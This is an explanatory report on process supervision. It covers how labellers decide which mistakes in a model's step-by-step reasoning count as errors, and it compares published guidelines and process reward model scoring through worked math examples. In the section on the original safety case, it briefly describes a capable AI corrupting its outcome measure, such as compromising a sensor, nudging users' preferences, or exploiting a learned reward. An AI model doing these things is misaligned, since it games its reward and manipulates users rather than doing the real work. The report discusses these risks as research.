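# Deciding which reasoning errors count when labelling a model's steps

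## Step labels and the question of which mistakes count

Process supervision trains and tests AI models by having a judge assess each step of a model's reasoning, not only the final answer. Researchers developed it mainly on mathematics problems, where a model writes out its working line by line and people mark each line as right or wrong. Those people need a rule for what counts as a mistake, and the hard cases are mistakes that don't change the final answer.

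*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes ten randomly sampled solutions from a DeepMind model, one of which is a case of this kind. The problem asks how many jellyfish are in a tank if a fifth of them are large, a third of the large ones change colour under ultraviolet light, and 6 jellyfish change colour. The model correctly works out that 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15 of all the jellyfish change colour. It should then divide 6 by 1/15 to get 90, but it writes 15/(1/15) = 90 instead. This equation uses 15 where it should use 6, the number of jellyfish that changed colour, and it is also false, because 15 divided by 1/15 is 225. The final answer of 90 is still correct.

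Should a labeller mark that step wrong? The line as written is false, and 90 does not follow from it. But the error looks like a writing slip, since the number 6 appears earlier in the same sentence and most readers would put it where it belongs. Uesato and colleagues printed the solution with a note that its final answer is correct, but did not say whether its steps are.

### From step labels to a score

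The jellyfish solution is a trace, which is a model's written solution, divided into steps and ending in a final answer. Outcome supervision trains or grades a model by the final answer alone. A program can compare that answer with a reference answer, which the dataset treats as correct. Process supervision uses step labels, which are marks such as "correct", "neutral" or "incorrect" that a judge gives to individual steps.

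No simple program can check a sentence of informal reasoning, so Uesato and colleagues recruited people to do it. Each annotator saw the problem, the dataset's solution and the model's trace, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. Every earlier step counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This is first-error labelling, in which the labeller does not separately judge the steps after the first mistake that counts under the rule.

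People cannot read every trace a model produces, so researchers train a reward model to score them. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a trace's final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels to score the steps of new traces. For the jellyfish trace, the ORM's training target is "correct" throughout because 90 matches the reference answer, but the PRM's target depends on how the labeller judged 15/(1/15).

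That decision enters the training through a short formula, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give in its standard form. For step *t* the PRM outputs a number *r*ₜ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the step is correct. The label *y*ₜ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. Training reduces the loss

−*y*ₜ log *r*ₜ − (1 − *y*ₜ) log(1 − *r*ₜ).

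If the label is 1, only the first term remains, and the loss shrinks as *r*ₜ rises towards 1. If the label is 0, only the second term remains, and the loss shrinks as *r*ₜ falls towards 0. Training on each label therefore pushes the PRM's estimates for similar steps up or down.

To compare whole traces, the step scores have to become one number. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a study from OpenAI, defined the score of a trace as the probability that every step in it is correct, and computed this by multiplying the step probabilities together:

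score = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ.

In a hypothetical trace, five steps at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.90. If one of the five drops to 0.2, the trace score falls to about 0.18, and a system that picks the best of many traces will almost certainly pick another. Whether a trace with a slip like the jellyfish one is kept therefore depends on whether the PRM has learned to treat such slips as errors. Scoring ambiguous steps involves the same choice. Lightman and colleagues allowed a "neutral" label for these steps, and got their best results when they multiplied the step scores and counted neutral steps as correct.

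### The original case for judging steps

The case for process supervision was largely about safety. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the research organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit, made it in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022). Outcome training rewards whatever scores well on some measure of results, and no measure fully separates what is good from what seems good. A sufficiently capable system may find it easier to corrupt the measure, for instance by compromising a sensor, than to do the work. If people instead approve each step on its own merits, there is no outcome measure to game. Stuhlmüller and Byun also made the practical argument that outcome data for long-range forecasts and policy decisions are expensive or impossible to get.

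Uesato and colleagues made the safety argument more concrete. If a developer trains an assistant to maximise its users' total satisfaction over many conversations, the assistant could gain by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action separately, the assistant may still nudge users, but it gets no reward for the later change in their preferences, so training does not select for nudging. They acknowledged that people can only judge steps they understand, and that a written trace need not match the computation inside the network.

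Safer methods sometimes reduce a model's performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, and developers under pressure to release the most capable model may decline to use them. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) claimed that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, because it is safer and also performs better.

The experiments measured how often models trained or selected in each way got answers wrong and how often they reasoned badly. None of them tested a system that had anything to gain from tampering, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that their dataset was too narrow for studying certain safety problems.

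### What the first comparisons measured

Uesato and colleagues worked with GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. Their most outcome-based method started from a prompt with five worked examples. The model wrote many traces per problem, and the researchers trained it on those that ended in the right answer. Their most process-based method without a reward model trained it to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. At test time, each model wrote 96 traces per problem, and the researchers took the most common answer as its final answer.

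The two methods had similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% for training on final answers and 22.3% for imitation. The researchers then took 200 problems that each model had answered correctly and had people check the steps. At least one step was incorrect in 19.8% of the traces after training on final answers, compared with 11.4% after imitation. This report calls a trace with a correct final answer but at least one incorrect step a right-answer flawed trace. In one that the researchers singled out as bad, the problem is about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The trace reaches the correct total of 12 masks in two days using the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

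The gap is less certain than it looks from the averages. Two people rated each trace, and the share counted as flawed depends on whether both must object or one objection is enough. That share runs from 7.9% to 31.7% for final-answer training and from 4.8% to 18.0% for imitation, so the ranges overlap widely. The two models also had different starting points. When the researchers added final-answer training to the imitation-trained model, wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2% and flawed reasoning rose only from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Imitating good solutions clearly seems to help the reasoning, but there is weaker evidence that rewarding final answers damages it.

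Although the ORM had learned only from final answers, its predictions surprisingly agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it had trained on (77%). Using it to choose among the imitation model's 96 traces cut the rate of flawed reasoning from 11.4% to 4.4%, close to the PRM's 3.5%. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than computing the answer internally, and that in mathematics bad steps seldom lead to good answers. They warned against expecting the same in other domains, where bad behaviour can help to produce highly rated results. The jellyfish trace comes from a model trained against an ORM, and at test time an ORM ranked that trace above every other sampled trace that ended in 90.

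Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with harder problems from the MATH dataset. Uesato and colleagues had trained their PRM on 9,856 step labels, whereas Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000, on 75,000 traces, and released them as PRM800K. For each of 500 test problems, a model wrote 1,860 traces and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The PRM's selection had the right final answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the ORM's and 69.6% for the most common answer.

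A program produced these figures by grading the final answers of the chosen traces, and nobody checked in this test whether the reasoning was sound. A PRM would have lost no points for picking traces that reached right answers through flawed reasoning. The result is therefore good evidence that step labels help to find right answers, but little direct evidence about whether the chosen arguments were sound.

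The training sets were not comparable either. The ORM was trained on about ten times as many traces, sampled at random, while the PRM's traces were mostly wrong-answer solutions that earlier versions of the PRM had rated highly. The team therefore ran a controlled test with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained three sets of reward models on identical traces, labelled by the large PRM's judgements of individual steps, by its judgements of whole traces, or by a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best, and the large PRM's whole-trace labels beat the final-answer check. Lightman and colleagues attributed the second result to better labels for traces that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning, though they added that MATH arguably overstates how common such traces are. If their explanation is right, labelling these traces as correct makes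 a reward model worse even at selecting right answers.

### Step labels in 2025 and 2026

Step labels did not become the main way to train reasoning models. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and code came from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on results that a program can check, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of its R1 model and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that steps in general reasoning are hard to define, that the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and that a model in training learns to exploit a learned reward. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), DeepSeek found PRMs good at choosing the best of several responses, but not worth the extra computation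 in large-scale training.

PRMs are still widely used for other purposes. Zheng and colleagues describe using them to rank finished traces, steer a search while the model is still writing, or supply rewards during training, in code and web navigation as well as mathematics. *FaithMed* (2026) applies step rewards to medical reasoning, where a judge compares each step with a rubric. DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning for proofs, which often have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning". They trained a verifier that gives a whole proof 1, 0.5 or 0, where 0.5 means the logic is sound but there are minor errors or omitted details. They then used the verifier as the reward for a model that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

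### Two tests for a mistake

Anyone or any model judging reasoning needs a rule for which mistakes count. This report uses "material error" for a mistake that the labeller must mark under the rule in use. The two competing standards for materiality are the answer test and the argument test. Under the answer test, a mistake is material if it changes the final answer or stops the solver from reaching the right one. Under the argument test, a mistake is material if it means the written argument no longer supports its conclusion.

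Current work uses both tests. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before, which is close to the argument test. Many automatic labelling methods instead accept a step if some continuation from it reaches the right answer. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) object in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a step can be incorrect even if the right answer is still reachable from it.

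The jellyfish step passes the answer test but, as written, fails the argument test. One argument for letting it pass is that a teacher might take off half a mark or nothing, whereas labelling it "incorrect" puts it in the same category as a hopeless step. Multiplying the step scores then gives the whole trace a low score.

But a second trace could have the same wrong number followed by correct arithmetic, 15/(1/15) = 225, and give 225 as its final answer. Read literally, this trace contains one mistake, while the printed one contains two, a wrong number and a false equation, which happen to cancel. The printed trace passes the answer test and the second trace fails it, even though the printed trace has more mistakes.

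Uesato and colleagues noted that a person who evaluates reasoning steps may be judging the steps themselves or deferring to the outcome. A labeller who excuses a mistake because the final answer was still right is deferring to the outcome, which is the standard that step labels were meant to replace. The labels would still show where the reasoning first went wrong in traces with wrong answers, but every step would pass in traces with right answers, exactly as under outcome supervision. The rates of 19.8% and 11.4% that Uesato and colleagues reported for flawed reasoning behind right answers would both be zero by definition, and "2 days in a day" would count as a correct step.

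## Writing the rule: what published guidelines count as an error

The instructions determine whether labellers may excuse a mistake because the answer is right. Uesato and colleagues defined a "major mistake" for their labellers as a step where "the information expressed is incorrect", or one that the solver would have to undo before reaching the correct solution.

The two conditions are joined by "or", so a step that meets either one counts. A false statement is therefore a major mistake however little it affects the rest of the solution, and this includes the jellyfish equation, 15/(1/15) = 90. But the word "major" suggests otherwise, and an annotator who remembered the word better than the definition could easily have let the equation pass.

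The condition about reaching the correct solution adds less than it seems to. A true statement cannot contradict the right answer, so a solver can always keep it. That leaves steps that are neither true nor false, such as choosing a method, where the meaning of "undoing" is unclear. A solver who abandons a method and starts again has arguably undone the choice, but the written solution still contains every line of the first attempt.

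One solution that Uesato and colleagues printed shows why it is hard to define an error. A bird flies 300 miles south, 36 miles north and 110 miles south to get from one home to another, and the problem asks how far apart the two homes are. The answer is 300 − 36 + 110 = 374 miles. The solver instead adds all three distances, states that the bird travels 446 miles between its homes, and gives 446 as the final answer. That statement is true, and the solver could still have gone on to find 374, but most people would say the solution went wrong there.

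The definition also does not cover true statements that do not follow from anything. If a solver guesses the right answer and writes it down, the information is correct and nothing needs undoing. Annotators may have marked such steps as errors anyway.

Uesato and colleagues originally asked annotators to write a corrected version of the mistaken step as well as mark it. They dropped this request because they could not explain the task precisely enough. Some corrections stayed too close to the dataset's own solution even when the trace was following a different, valid approach.

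### Correct, checkable and useful steps

OpenAI's instructions for PRM800K, the dataset collected by Lightman and colleagues, are much longer. Labellers marked each step Great, Okay or Bad (positive, neutral or negative in the paper). A Great step must be correct, easy to verify, appropriate to what came before, and insightful. An Okay step is correct but adds nothing of substance. A step is Bad if it has any of the listed faults, which include false statements, gibberish, irrelevant remarks, going round in circles and relying on a picture that isn't there. Labellers could choose Unsure for anything the instructions did not cover.

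Under the correctness condition, the labeller should mark a step Bad if it states anything wrong, even if most of the step is right. The label therefore depends on how the trace is divided into steps, since a longer step contains more statements that could be wrong.

The same instructions contain a section headed "Focus on substance, not nitpicks", so OpenAI evidently did not want labellers to penalise every small flaw. But labellers were also told to mark false statements Bad, and the two instructions are hard to follow together when the false statement is an aside. To decide whether it is a nitpick, the labeller has to judge whether the mistake matters.

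A step can also be Bad when everything in it is true. Labellers should need no more than about 30 seconds to verify a step. They may use a calculator, or look up a theorem if a quick search finds it, but if they need pencil and paper, the step is Bad because the solver has not explained it well enough. This condition depends on whether a reader can follow the argument, not on the final answer. It therefore varies with the reader, since a labeller who knows number theory well will pass steps that another cannot check.

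The condition about insight is less strict. A step in the wrong direction can still be rated Great, the highest mark, if a smart person might reasonably have tried it and the direction is not obviously hopeless. OpenAI allowed this because it wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts. To apply the condition, the labeller has to judge what a sensible solver could have known at that point.

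For the last step, labellers had to check that the final answer was correct and followed clearly from the reasoning. OpenAI illustrated this with the equation *x*² + *x* = 0. A solver factorises it as *x*(*x* + 1) = 0, notes that if *x* is not 0 then *x* + 1 = 0, and answers *x* = −1. The factorising step is good, and the next step is good or at worst okay, because neither contains anything false. The answer is bad because the solver never considered *x* = 0.

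In a second version, the task is to prove that the solutions are integers. The solver checks only −1 and says the proof is finished. The claim is true, since 0 is also an integer, but the last step still counts as bad. If the solver adds a sentence about *x* = 0, the whole proof counts as good. OpenAI therefore asked for a complete argument even when the conclusion was true. The labeller records the omission at the last step, although the solver dropped the case earlier.

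### What to do about missing justification

The guidelines disagree most about steps that are true, or at least plausible, but that the solver has not justified. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts mark the earliest error in 3,400 traces, mostly for competition and Olympiad problems. They listed four kinds of error:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula
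- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption
- conceptual errors, where the solver misunderstands a concept or the problem
- completeness errors, where the solver leaves out a crucial condition or a necessary justification and this affects "the solution's validity".

Completeness errors, such as a missing justification, are the only kind that must affect the solution's validity to count. A wrong calculation counts regardless. Zheng and colleagues did not define validity, which could mean that the reasoning holds or that the result is right. They also told annotators to use their own expertise to identify errors beyond those listed. The annotators did more than check results, since they found an error in 51.8% of the right-answer traces for Omni-MATH, the hardest set of problems. But that figure covers all kinds of error, so it does not show how they treated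 missing justifications.

Some models in ProcessBench split their work into many tiny paragraphs, and others wrote a few long ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore had a language model re-divide every trace into steps that each made a complete logical move.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for proofs and marks the first unjustified step, whether or not it is true. The labels come from Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model writes each step in both ordinary prose and Lean. The pipeline labels the first step that fails in Lean, and every later step, as incorrect. A second model then tries to filter out steps that failed only because of the formal syntax. The most common kind of error in the resulting dataset is the "unjustified assumption", defined as a claim asserted without support from the preceding steps.

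To audit the labels, they asked another model whether a strong grader would judge each flagged step to be true and "adequately justified by what precedes it". A step is therefore an error if it is false or unsupported. Uesato and colleagues also counted false steps as errors, but instead of unsupported steps they counted those that put the right answer out of reach.

"Justified" is also ambiguous. One proof in the LeanPRM benchmark concerns 1,985 whole numbers whose prime factors are all below 26. The solver sorts the numbers by which of the nine primes below 26 appear an odd number of times in their factorizations, which gives 512 possible patterns. In the fifth step, the solver argues that any set of more than 512 of these numbers must contain two with the same pattern. The solver can therefore keep removing matching pairs until 512 or fewer numbers remain, which yields at least (*n* −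 512)/2 pairs from *n* numbers.

Lean rejected the formal version of this step, and the pipeline labelled it an unjustified assumption. Yet the prose seems to give the full reason, and a human marker would probably accept the step. Of the four commercial models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested, two accepted every step of the proof and two first flagged an error at the next step. When they had a model audit 30 steps labelled as unjustified assumptions, it rated 13 as sound. They attribute this mainly to correct steps whose Lean versions had failed for formal reasons.

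Their treatment of unfinished proofs resembles OpenAI's. If a proof stops before reaching its conclusion, its last step counts as incorrect. In one example, the last step only introduces the name *S* for the sum of some numbers. This is not a mistake in itself, but the step counts as incorrect because the rest of the proof is missing.

These differences may affect measured performance. A small verifier trained on LeanPRM beat one trained on PRM800K on four of five benchmarks, but scored lower on ProcessBench (74.9 against 83.0). Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this is mainly because their verifier learned to flag unjustified steps that the ProcessBench annotators had accepted. In a longer training run, the number of flags placed before the annotators' first error rose from 158 to 379, which fits that explanation. But the training data changed during the run, and the researchers did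 not inspect the early flags. PRM800K's problems and solutions also resemble those in ProcessBench more closely, which could account for some of the gap.

### Counting every false claim

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, took almost the opposite view of justification. They labelled 237 traces for difficult physics questions, marking the first step containing a false claim about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. They did not count omitted derivations as errors, or plausible claims without support unless those claims were demonstrably false.

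A false claim counts as an error whatever its effect, even if the solver later corrects it, nothing depends on it, or a different mistake causes the wrong answer. Solvers may explore an approach and abandon it, as in PRM800K, but a false statement made while exploring is still an error. In an example given to annotators, the problem gives a height of *R*, but step 2 uses 2*R*. Step 2 is the first error, even though a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer.

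Yeadon and colleagues chose this rule to spare annotators "a second and less reliable judgement about downstream causal importance". An annotator only has to know what is true to name the first false claim, whereas naming the step that made the answer wrong means working out what would have happened without each mistake. The rule also keeps the final answer out of the decision. But a solver can skip the hardest part of an argument and still pass if the skipped part happens to be true. That would be a serious gap for proofs, which are meant to justify their conclusions.

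These guidelines therefore treat an unexplained but true step very differently. It is Bad in PRM800K if the labeller cannot quickly verify it, and incorrect under LeanPRM's standard. In ProcessBench, it is an error only if the missing explanation makes the reasoning invalid. Yeadon and colleagues would accept the step, and so would Uesato and colleagues on a literal reading of their definition.

### Rules that mention the final answer

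Some work needs a different kind of rule because the steps are actions, and an action such as a search query is neither true nor false. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested models that answer questions using tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a source of stock prices. Annotators marked a step correct if it was "a reasonable action towards achieving the final answer", and incorrect if it was nonsensical, wrong or not such an action.

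In this rule, the final answer is a goal. An annotator can judge whether a search was sensible without knowing the answer, and a sensible search may find nothing. OpenAI's condition about insight works similarly.

Nath and colleagues also had annotators rewrite each incorrect step, and the model then continued from the corrected version. Every step therefore has a sound starting point and can receive its own label. Without these corrections, the steps after an error are hard to label as either correct or incorrect. If a solver writes *x* = 2 where it should be 3, for example, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number. This problem led Zheng and colleagues to stop at the earliest error.

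*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the answer more directly. It turned the PRM800K criteria into a prompt for a language model, which labelled solutions to multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law and history. Most of the wording stayed close to OpenAI's, but the prompt added that a step is BAD if it "contradicts the ground truth answer".

For a multiple-choice question, this covers any step that rules out the listed answer, even if the solver has good reasons. An error in the answer key therefore becomes an error in the labels. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and judged the reference answer incorrect or physically defective in 16 of them.

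Zeng and colleagues tested how much their prompt mattered by removing both the reference answer and the definitions of GOOD, OK and BAD. On traces that the full prompt had labelled as entirely correct, agreement with the researchers' own judgements fell from 83% to 7%. On traces that it had labelled as containing an error, agreement fell from 70% to 62%. Because they removed both at once, the test does not show how much of each drop came from losing the definitions and how much from losing the answer.

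The table sets out the main conditions and how each one refers to the final answer.

| Guideline | What counts as an error | Reference to the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | The step contains incorrect information | None |
| Uesato and colleagues | The solver must undo the step to reach the correct solution | Whether the solver can still reach it |
| Lightman and colleagues, PRM800K | The step states something false or is hard to verify | None |
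| Lightman and colleagues, PRM800K | The step leads to an obvious dead end or goes in circles | As a goal |
| Lightman and colleagues, PRM800K | The final answer is wrong, incomplete or does not follow | Must be correct and have support from the reasoning |
| Zheng and colleagues, ProcessBench | The step contains a mathematical, logical or conceptual error | None |
| Zheng and colleagues, ProcessBench | A missing condition or justification affects validity | Unclear, as "validity" has no definition |
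| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | The step lacks justification | None |
| Yeadon and colleagues | The step makes a false claim, whatever its effect | None |
| Nath and colleagues | The step is not a reasonable action | As a goal |
| Zeng and colleagues | The step contradicts the known answer | Direct comparison |

### Defining the answer test and the argument test

Most of these guidelines mix several standards, so it helps to define the two tests more exactly, separately from any of them.

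Under the answer test, only a mistake's effect on the final answer matters. For a finished trace, the labeller can imagine the same trace with the mistake corrected and everything after it recalculated. If the final answer would be different, the mistake is material. An unfinished trace has no final answer to compare, so the labeller has to judge whether the solver could still reach the right answer while leaving the mistake in place. These two methods can give different results, for example when a solver could have recovered from a mistake but didn't.

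The answer test also needs a definition of "the same answer". *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics and astronomy problems, uses a model to judge final answers, and accepts a match after reasonable rounding or a change of units, "even if the reasoning was imperfect". Yeadon and colleagues were less lenient about rounding and did not, for example, automatically treat 0.18 as equal to 0.175. Rounding too early may therefore count as a material mistake under one definition but not another.

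A labeller can apply the argument test by crossing out the mistaken claim and everything that depends on it. If the remaining lines still establish the conclusion, the mistake is immaterial. An omission is material if the conclusion needs the missing piece and a competent reader could not be expected to supply it. Labellers can disagree about what to expect of a competent reader, as the LeanPRM proof about 1,985 numbers showed, but anyone writing a rule about justification has to assume some kind of reader.

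*VeryTrace* (2026) applies the idea to single deductions. A model is given the premises, the claim and the stated rule of inference, and judges only whether the claim follows. A program checks the arithmetic separately, and another check tests whether the assumptions fit the problem. The trace passes only if every step does. This requirement is stricter than the argument test, because one bad deduction fails the whole trace even if it occurs in a side branch that the solver later abandons.

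A mistake can be material under the argument test but not under the answer test. One physics question that Yeadon and colleagues used asks, in part, whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when a player fits a mute to the bridge of a violin. The model answered "down" because another quantity in the question, an amplitude, decreases. The answer is correct, since the mute adds mass and so lowers the frequency. But if a labeller crosses out the remark about the amplitude, nothing left in the response supports the answer.

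Valid reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer. In the bird problem, every distance is right and the argument fully supports its conclusion that the bird travels 446 miles, but the question was about something else. A strict reader might object that the final line, taken as an answer to the actual question, does not follow from the argument.

A clearer case is a question about metal fatigue that Yeadon and colleagues dropped from their study. The solver has to choose a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes 10⁷, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice. A solver that states it will use 10⁶ and then calculates correctly has given a sound argument, but its final answer does not match the reference. A labeller who applies the answer test using the reference answer would have to call the choice of 10⁶ a material mistake.

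The choice of rule can make a large difference to the count. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 right-answer flawed traces and sorted them by the role of the first false claim:

| Role of the false claim | Traces |
|---|---|
| In an exploratory branch, or repaired before the conclusion | 8 |
| A supplementary claim | 7 |
| A numerical or algebraic error that leaves the requested conclusion unchanged | 7 |
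| A substantive failure in the argument for the answer | 2 |

Under their own rule, all 24 count as errors. Under the answer test, none do, because every final answer is correct. Under the argument test, the two substantive failures clearly count, and the 15 claims that the solver repaired or that were irrelevant clearly don't.

The seven numerical and algebraic errors are harder to classify. If the conclusion rests on a wrong number, crossing out that number removes the conclusion's support, so the mistake is material. A more lenient labeller might reason that the right number would have led to the same conclusion. That is a fair defence if the labeller has redone the calculation, but a labeller who has only noticed that the final answer is correct is applying the answer test. The total under the argument test is therefore between two and nine, depending on how strictly the labeller applies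 it. The numbers are small and the researchers devised the categories themselves, but all of these totals come from the same 24 traces.

### Grades of severity

Some guidelines add a middle grade so that labellers don't have to mark every doubtful step "correct" or "incorrect". The best-known example is PRM800K's neutral label, which Lightman and colleagues described in two ways. In the main text, neutral indicates ambiguity and covers steps that are subtly misleading, as well as poor suggestions that are still technically valid. In the appendix, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, but makes no progress towards the solution. A misleading step could therefore be neutral under the first description and negative under the second.

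The labelling instructions are closer to the appendix. Okay steps are correct but redundant, or they stall. In one published record, the solver begins by restating that the goal is to find the largest number that divides both given numbers, and the labeller marked this step neutral. The instructions also give the example of a solver who looks for the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ by listing 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The early lines are Great because they help reveal a pattern. Somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰ the labeller should switch to Okay. The lines are still correct, but the grade measures usefulness, and the solver should have noticed the pattern by then.

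Lightman and colleagues allowed neutral labels in order to postpone the decision about ambiguous steps until they used the PRM to choose among solutions. Counting neutral steps as correct and multiplying the step scores worked best, but the alternatives did almost as well:

| | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

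The figures are the percentage of 500 test problems for which the chosen solution had the right final answer. The best and worst differ by 0.8 percentage points, or four problems. If labellers followed the instructions, most neutral steps contained no error, so the experiment mainly compared two ways of treating true but unhelpful remarks. The small difference therefore does not show that minor errors are harmless.

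Zeng and colleagues prompted their model to grade each step GOOD, OK or BAD, but gave GOOD and OK steps the same label, 1, in the PRM's training data. The distinction may still have helped the model reason about each step.

Graders of proofs use middle grades for actual mistakes. The DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier, for example, gives 0.5 for minor errors or omitted details. Because there is no separate final answer to check, a "minor" error has to be one despite which the argument still holds. This is the argument test with partial credit, although the single grade of 0.5 does not distinguish small false statements from small gaps.

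It can be useful to separate steps that are still open from steps diagnosed as flawed, as *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) does. A gap needs more work and may turn out to be harmless, but a correctly diagnosed flaw means the step has to change. In one of the paper's examples, a checking system traced many open steps back to a few underlying gaps. Once it had closed those gaps, the remaining steps passed in sequence. It also diagnosed a flaw, but withdrew the diagnosis because the supposed counterexample did not address the exact statement in the proof.

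Partial credit works less well when a system multiplies step scores. Suppose that labellers gave 0.5 to each step with a minor error, and that a PRM trained on these labels with the loss from the previous section. For such a step the loss would be

−½ log *r* − ½ log(1 − *r*),

which is smallest at *r* = 0.5. If the PRM scored every other step as 1, a trace with three minor errors would receive 0.5³ = 0.125. A trace with a single step that the PRM considered very probably wrong, at 0.2, would rank above it. Taking the lowest step score instead would give the trace with minor errors 0.5 however many it had. Neither result is obviously what a labeller means by "minor".

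Reducing a grading scale to two values also means deciding which mistakes matter. Human graders gave each proof in IMO-GradingBench one of four grades. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues needed a yes-or-no verdict, so they counted a proof as correct only if it had the top grade, which about 30% of the proofs did. This put almost complete proofs in the same class as the worst ones. Zeng and colleagues had merged their middle grade with the one above it, but their middle grade was for steps without errors.

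More detailed grades are useful only if labellers use them. In a pilot study, Yeadon and colleagues asked six annotators to mark the first error in each trace and also to judge the type of error and the trace's coherence. The annotators gave the same coherence rating in 92.2% of 103 judgements, and two of the error types accounted for 74.5% of 98 judgements. The researchers dropped both questions. Zheng and colleagues did not ask for error types, because they considered sorting errors by type impractical.

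Yeadon and colleagues had annotators mark the first false claim without having to decide whether it mattered. After the labelling, the researchers sorted the 24 flawed traces that had reached the right answer by the role the claim played. Someone who prefers the argument test can therefore excuse the harmless false claims later. If annotators had excused them at the start, nobody could recover them from the labels.

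## Applying the rule to difficult steps

Uesato and colleagues printed five traces with right final answers in which an annotator had marked a step as wrong. They picked the traces at random from the output of the model trained on final answers. The mathematics is simple, but most of the marked steps are debatable. The label often depends on whether the labeller marks the first false claim, as Yeadon and colleagues did, or applies the answer test or the argument test.

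### Slips that leave the answer right

In one problem, Carl buys 60 cookies at $0.10 each and pays with a $10 bill. The model correctly wrote that he spent 60 × $0.10 = $6 and received $4 in change. But the model could call a calculator in the middle of a line, and it entered the price as 0.1000000000000002. The calculator returned 6.00000000000001, the model wrote 6, and the annotator marked the step as an error.

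The entry contains a false price, so a labeller who marks the first false claim has to decide whether a calculator entry is a claim. The entry doesn't count as an error under the other two rules, because the final answer is right and the line still reads 60 × $0.10 = $6 if the labeller crosses out the entry.

The next trace has more serious problems. Julia's boat takes in two litres of water for every ten feet she rows. She rows 20 feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. The trace correctly works out that the shore is 80 feet away, which means 16 litres of water, but then makes three mistakes:

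- It says the boat takes in 0.2 litres for every 10 feet, when this is the figure for one foot.
- It calls the same figure 0.2 litres per second.
- It gives 80 × 0.2 as 1.6, because the model entered 0.02 into the calculator.

The trace concludes that the boat took in 1.6 litres, and then gives its final answer as 16.

The finished trace passes the answer test because 16 is right, but it fails the argument test because the working supports 1.6. Which step to mark is less clear. The annotator chose "0.2 litres for every 10 feet", the first false claim and the one that everything after it depends on. The solver then multiplies 0.2 by the number of feet, so a more generous labeller might read it as a figure per foot and mark the line with 1.6 instead.

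A trace doesn't pass the argument test just because a reader could easily work out 16 from the distance and the rate of the leak, which the trace gives before its first mistake. The problem statement also contains everything needed to find the right answer, so if readers could supply that much, every trace with a right answer would pass.

In the bread problem, Sam wants to sell 120 crates in a week. He sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, a total of 65, so he misses his target by 55. The trace subtracts the four numbers from 120 but adds them up as 55, and gets 120 − 55 = 65. This result should be the shortfall, but the next line treats it as the number of crates sold and calculates the shortfall as 120 − 65 = 55, which is correct only because the two mistakes cancel.

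The annotator marked the wrong total, which is the first false claim. The trace also fails the argument test because, although Sam did sell 65 crates, the solver got that number by calculating something else.

The answer test is hard to apply here because the result depends on whether the labeller corrects the mistakes separately or together. If the labeller corrects only the total, the solver gets 120 − 65 = 55, takes 55 as the number sold, and answers 65, which is wrong. Correcting only the second mistake also produces 65. Each correction changes the final answer when made alone, so each mistake is material, even though the printed answer is right and a labeller who checks only that answer will pass the trace. If the labeller corrects both mistakes together, the answer stays at 55 and neither counts.

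Mistakes can cancel in advanced work too. In one of the physics traces that Yeadon and colleagues collected, the solver included an extra factor, equal to 1 or −1, in each of two parts of a calculation. The two factors multiply to 1, so the final expression was correct.

The fourth trace adds up the sea creatures that two people caught. It correctly gets 19 + 13 = 32, leaves a blank line and gives 32 as the final answer. An annotator marked the blank line as an error, but Uesato and colleagues said they would consider the trace correct. It is also correct under all three rules, since a blank line contains no claim and no later step depends on it. If this had been a training trace, first-error labelling would also have labelled the correct final answer as an incorrect step.

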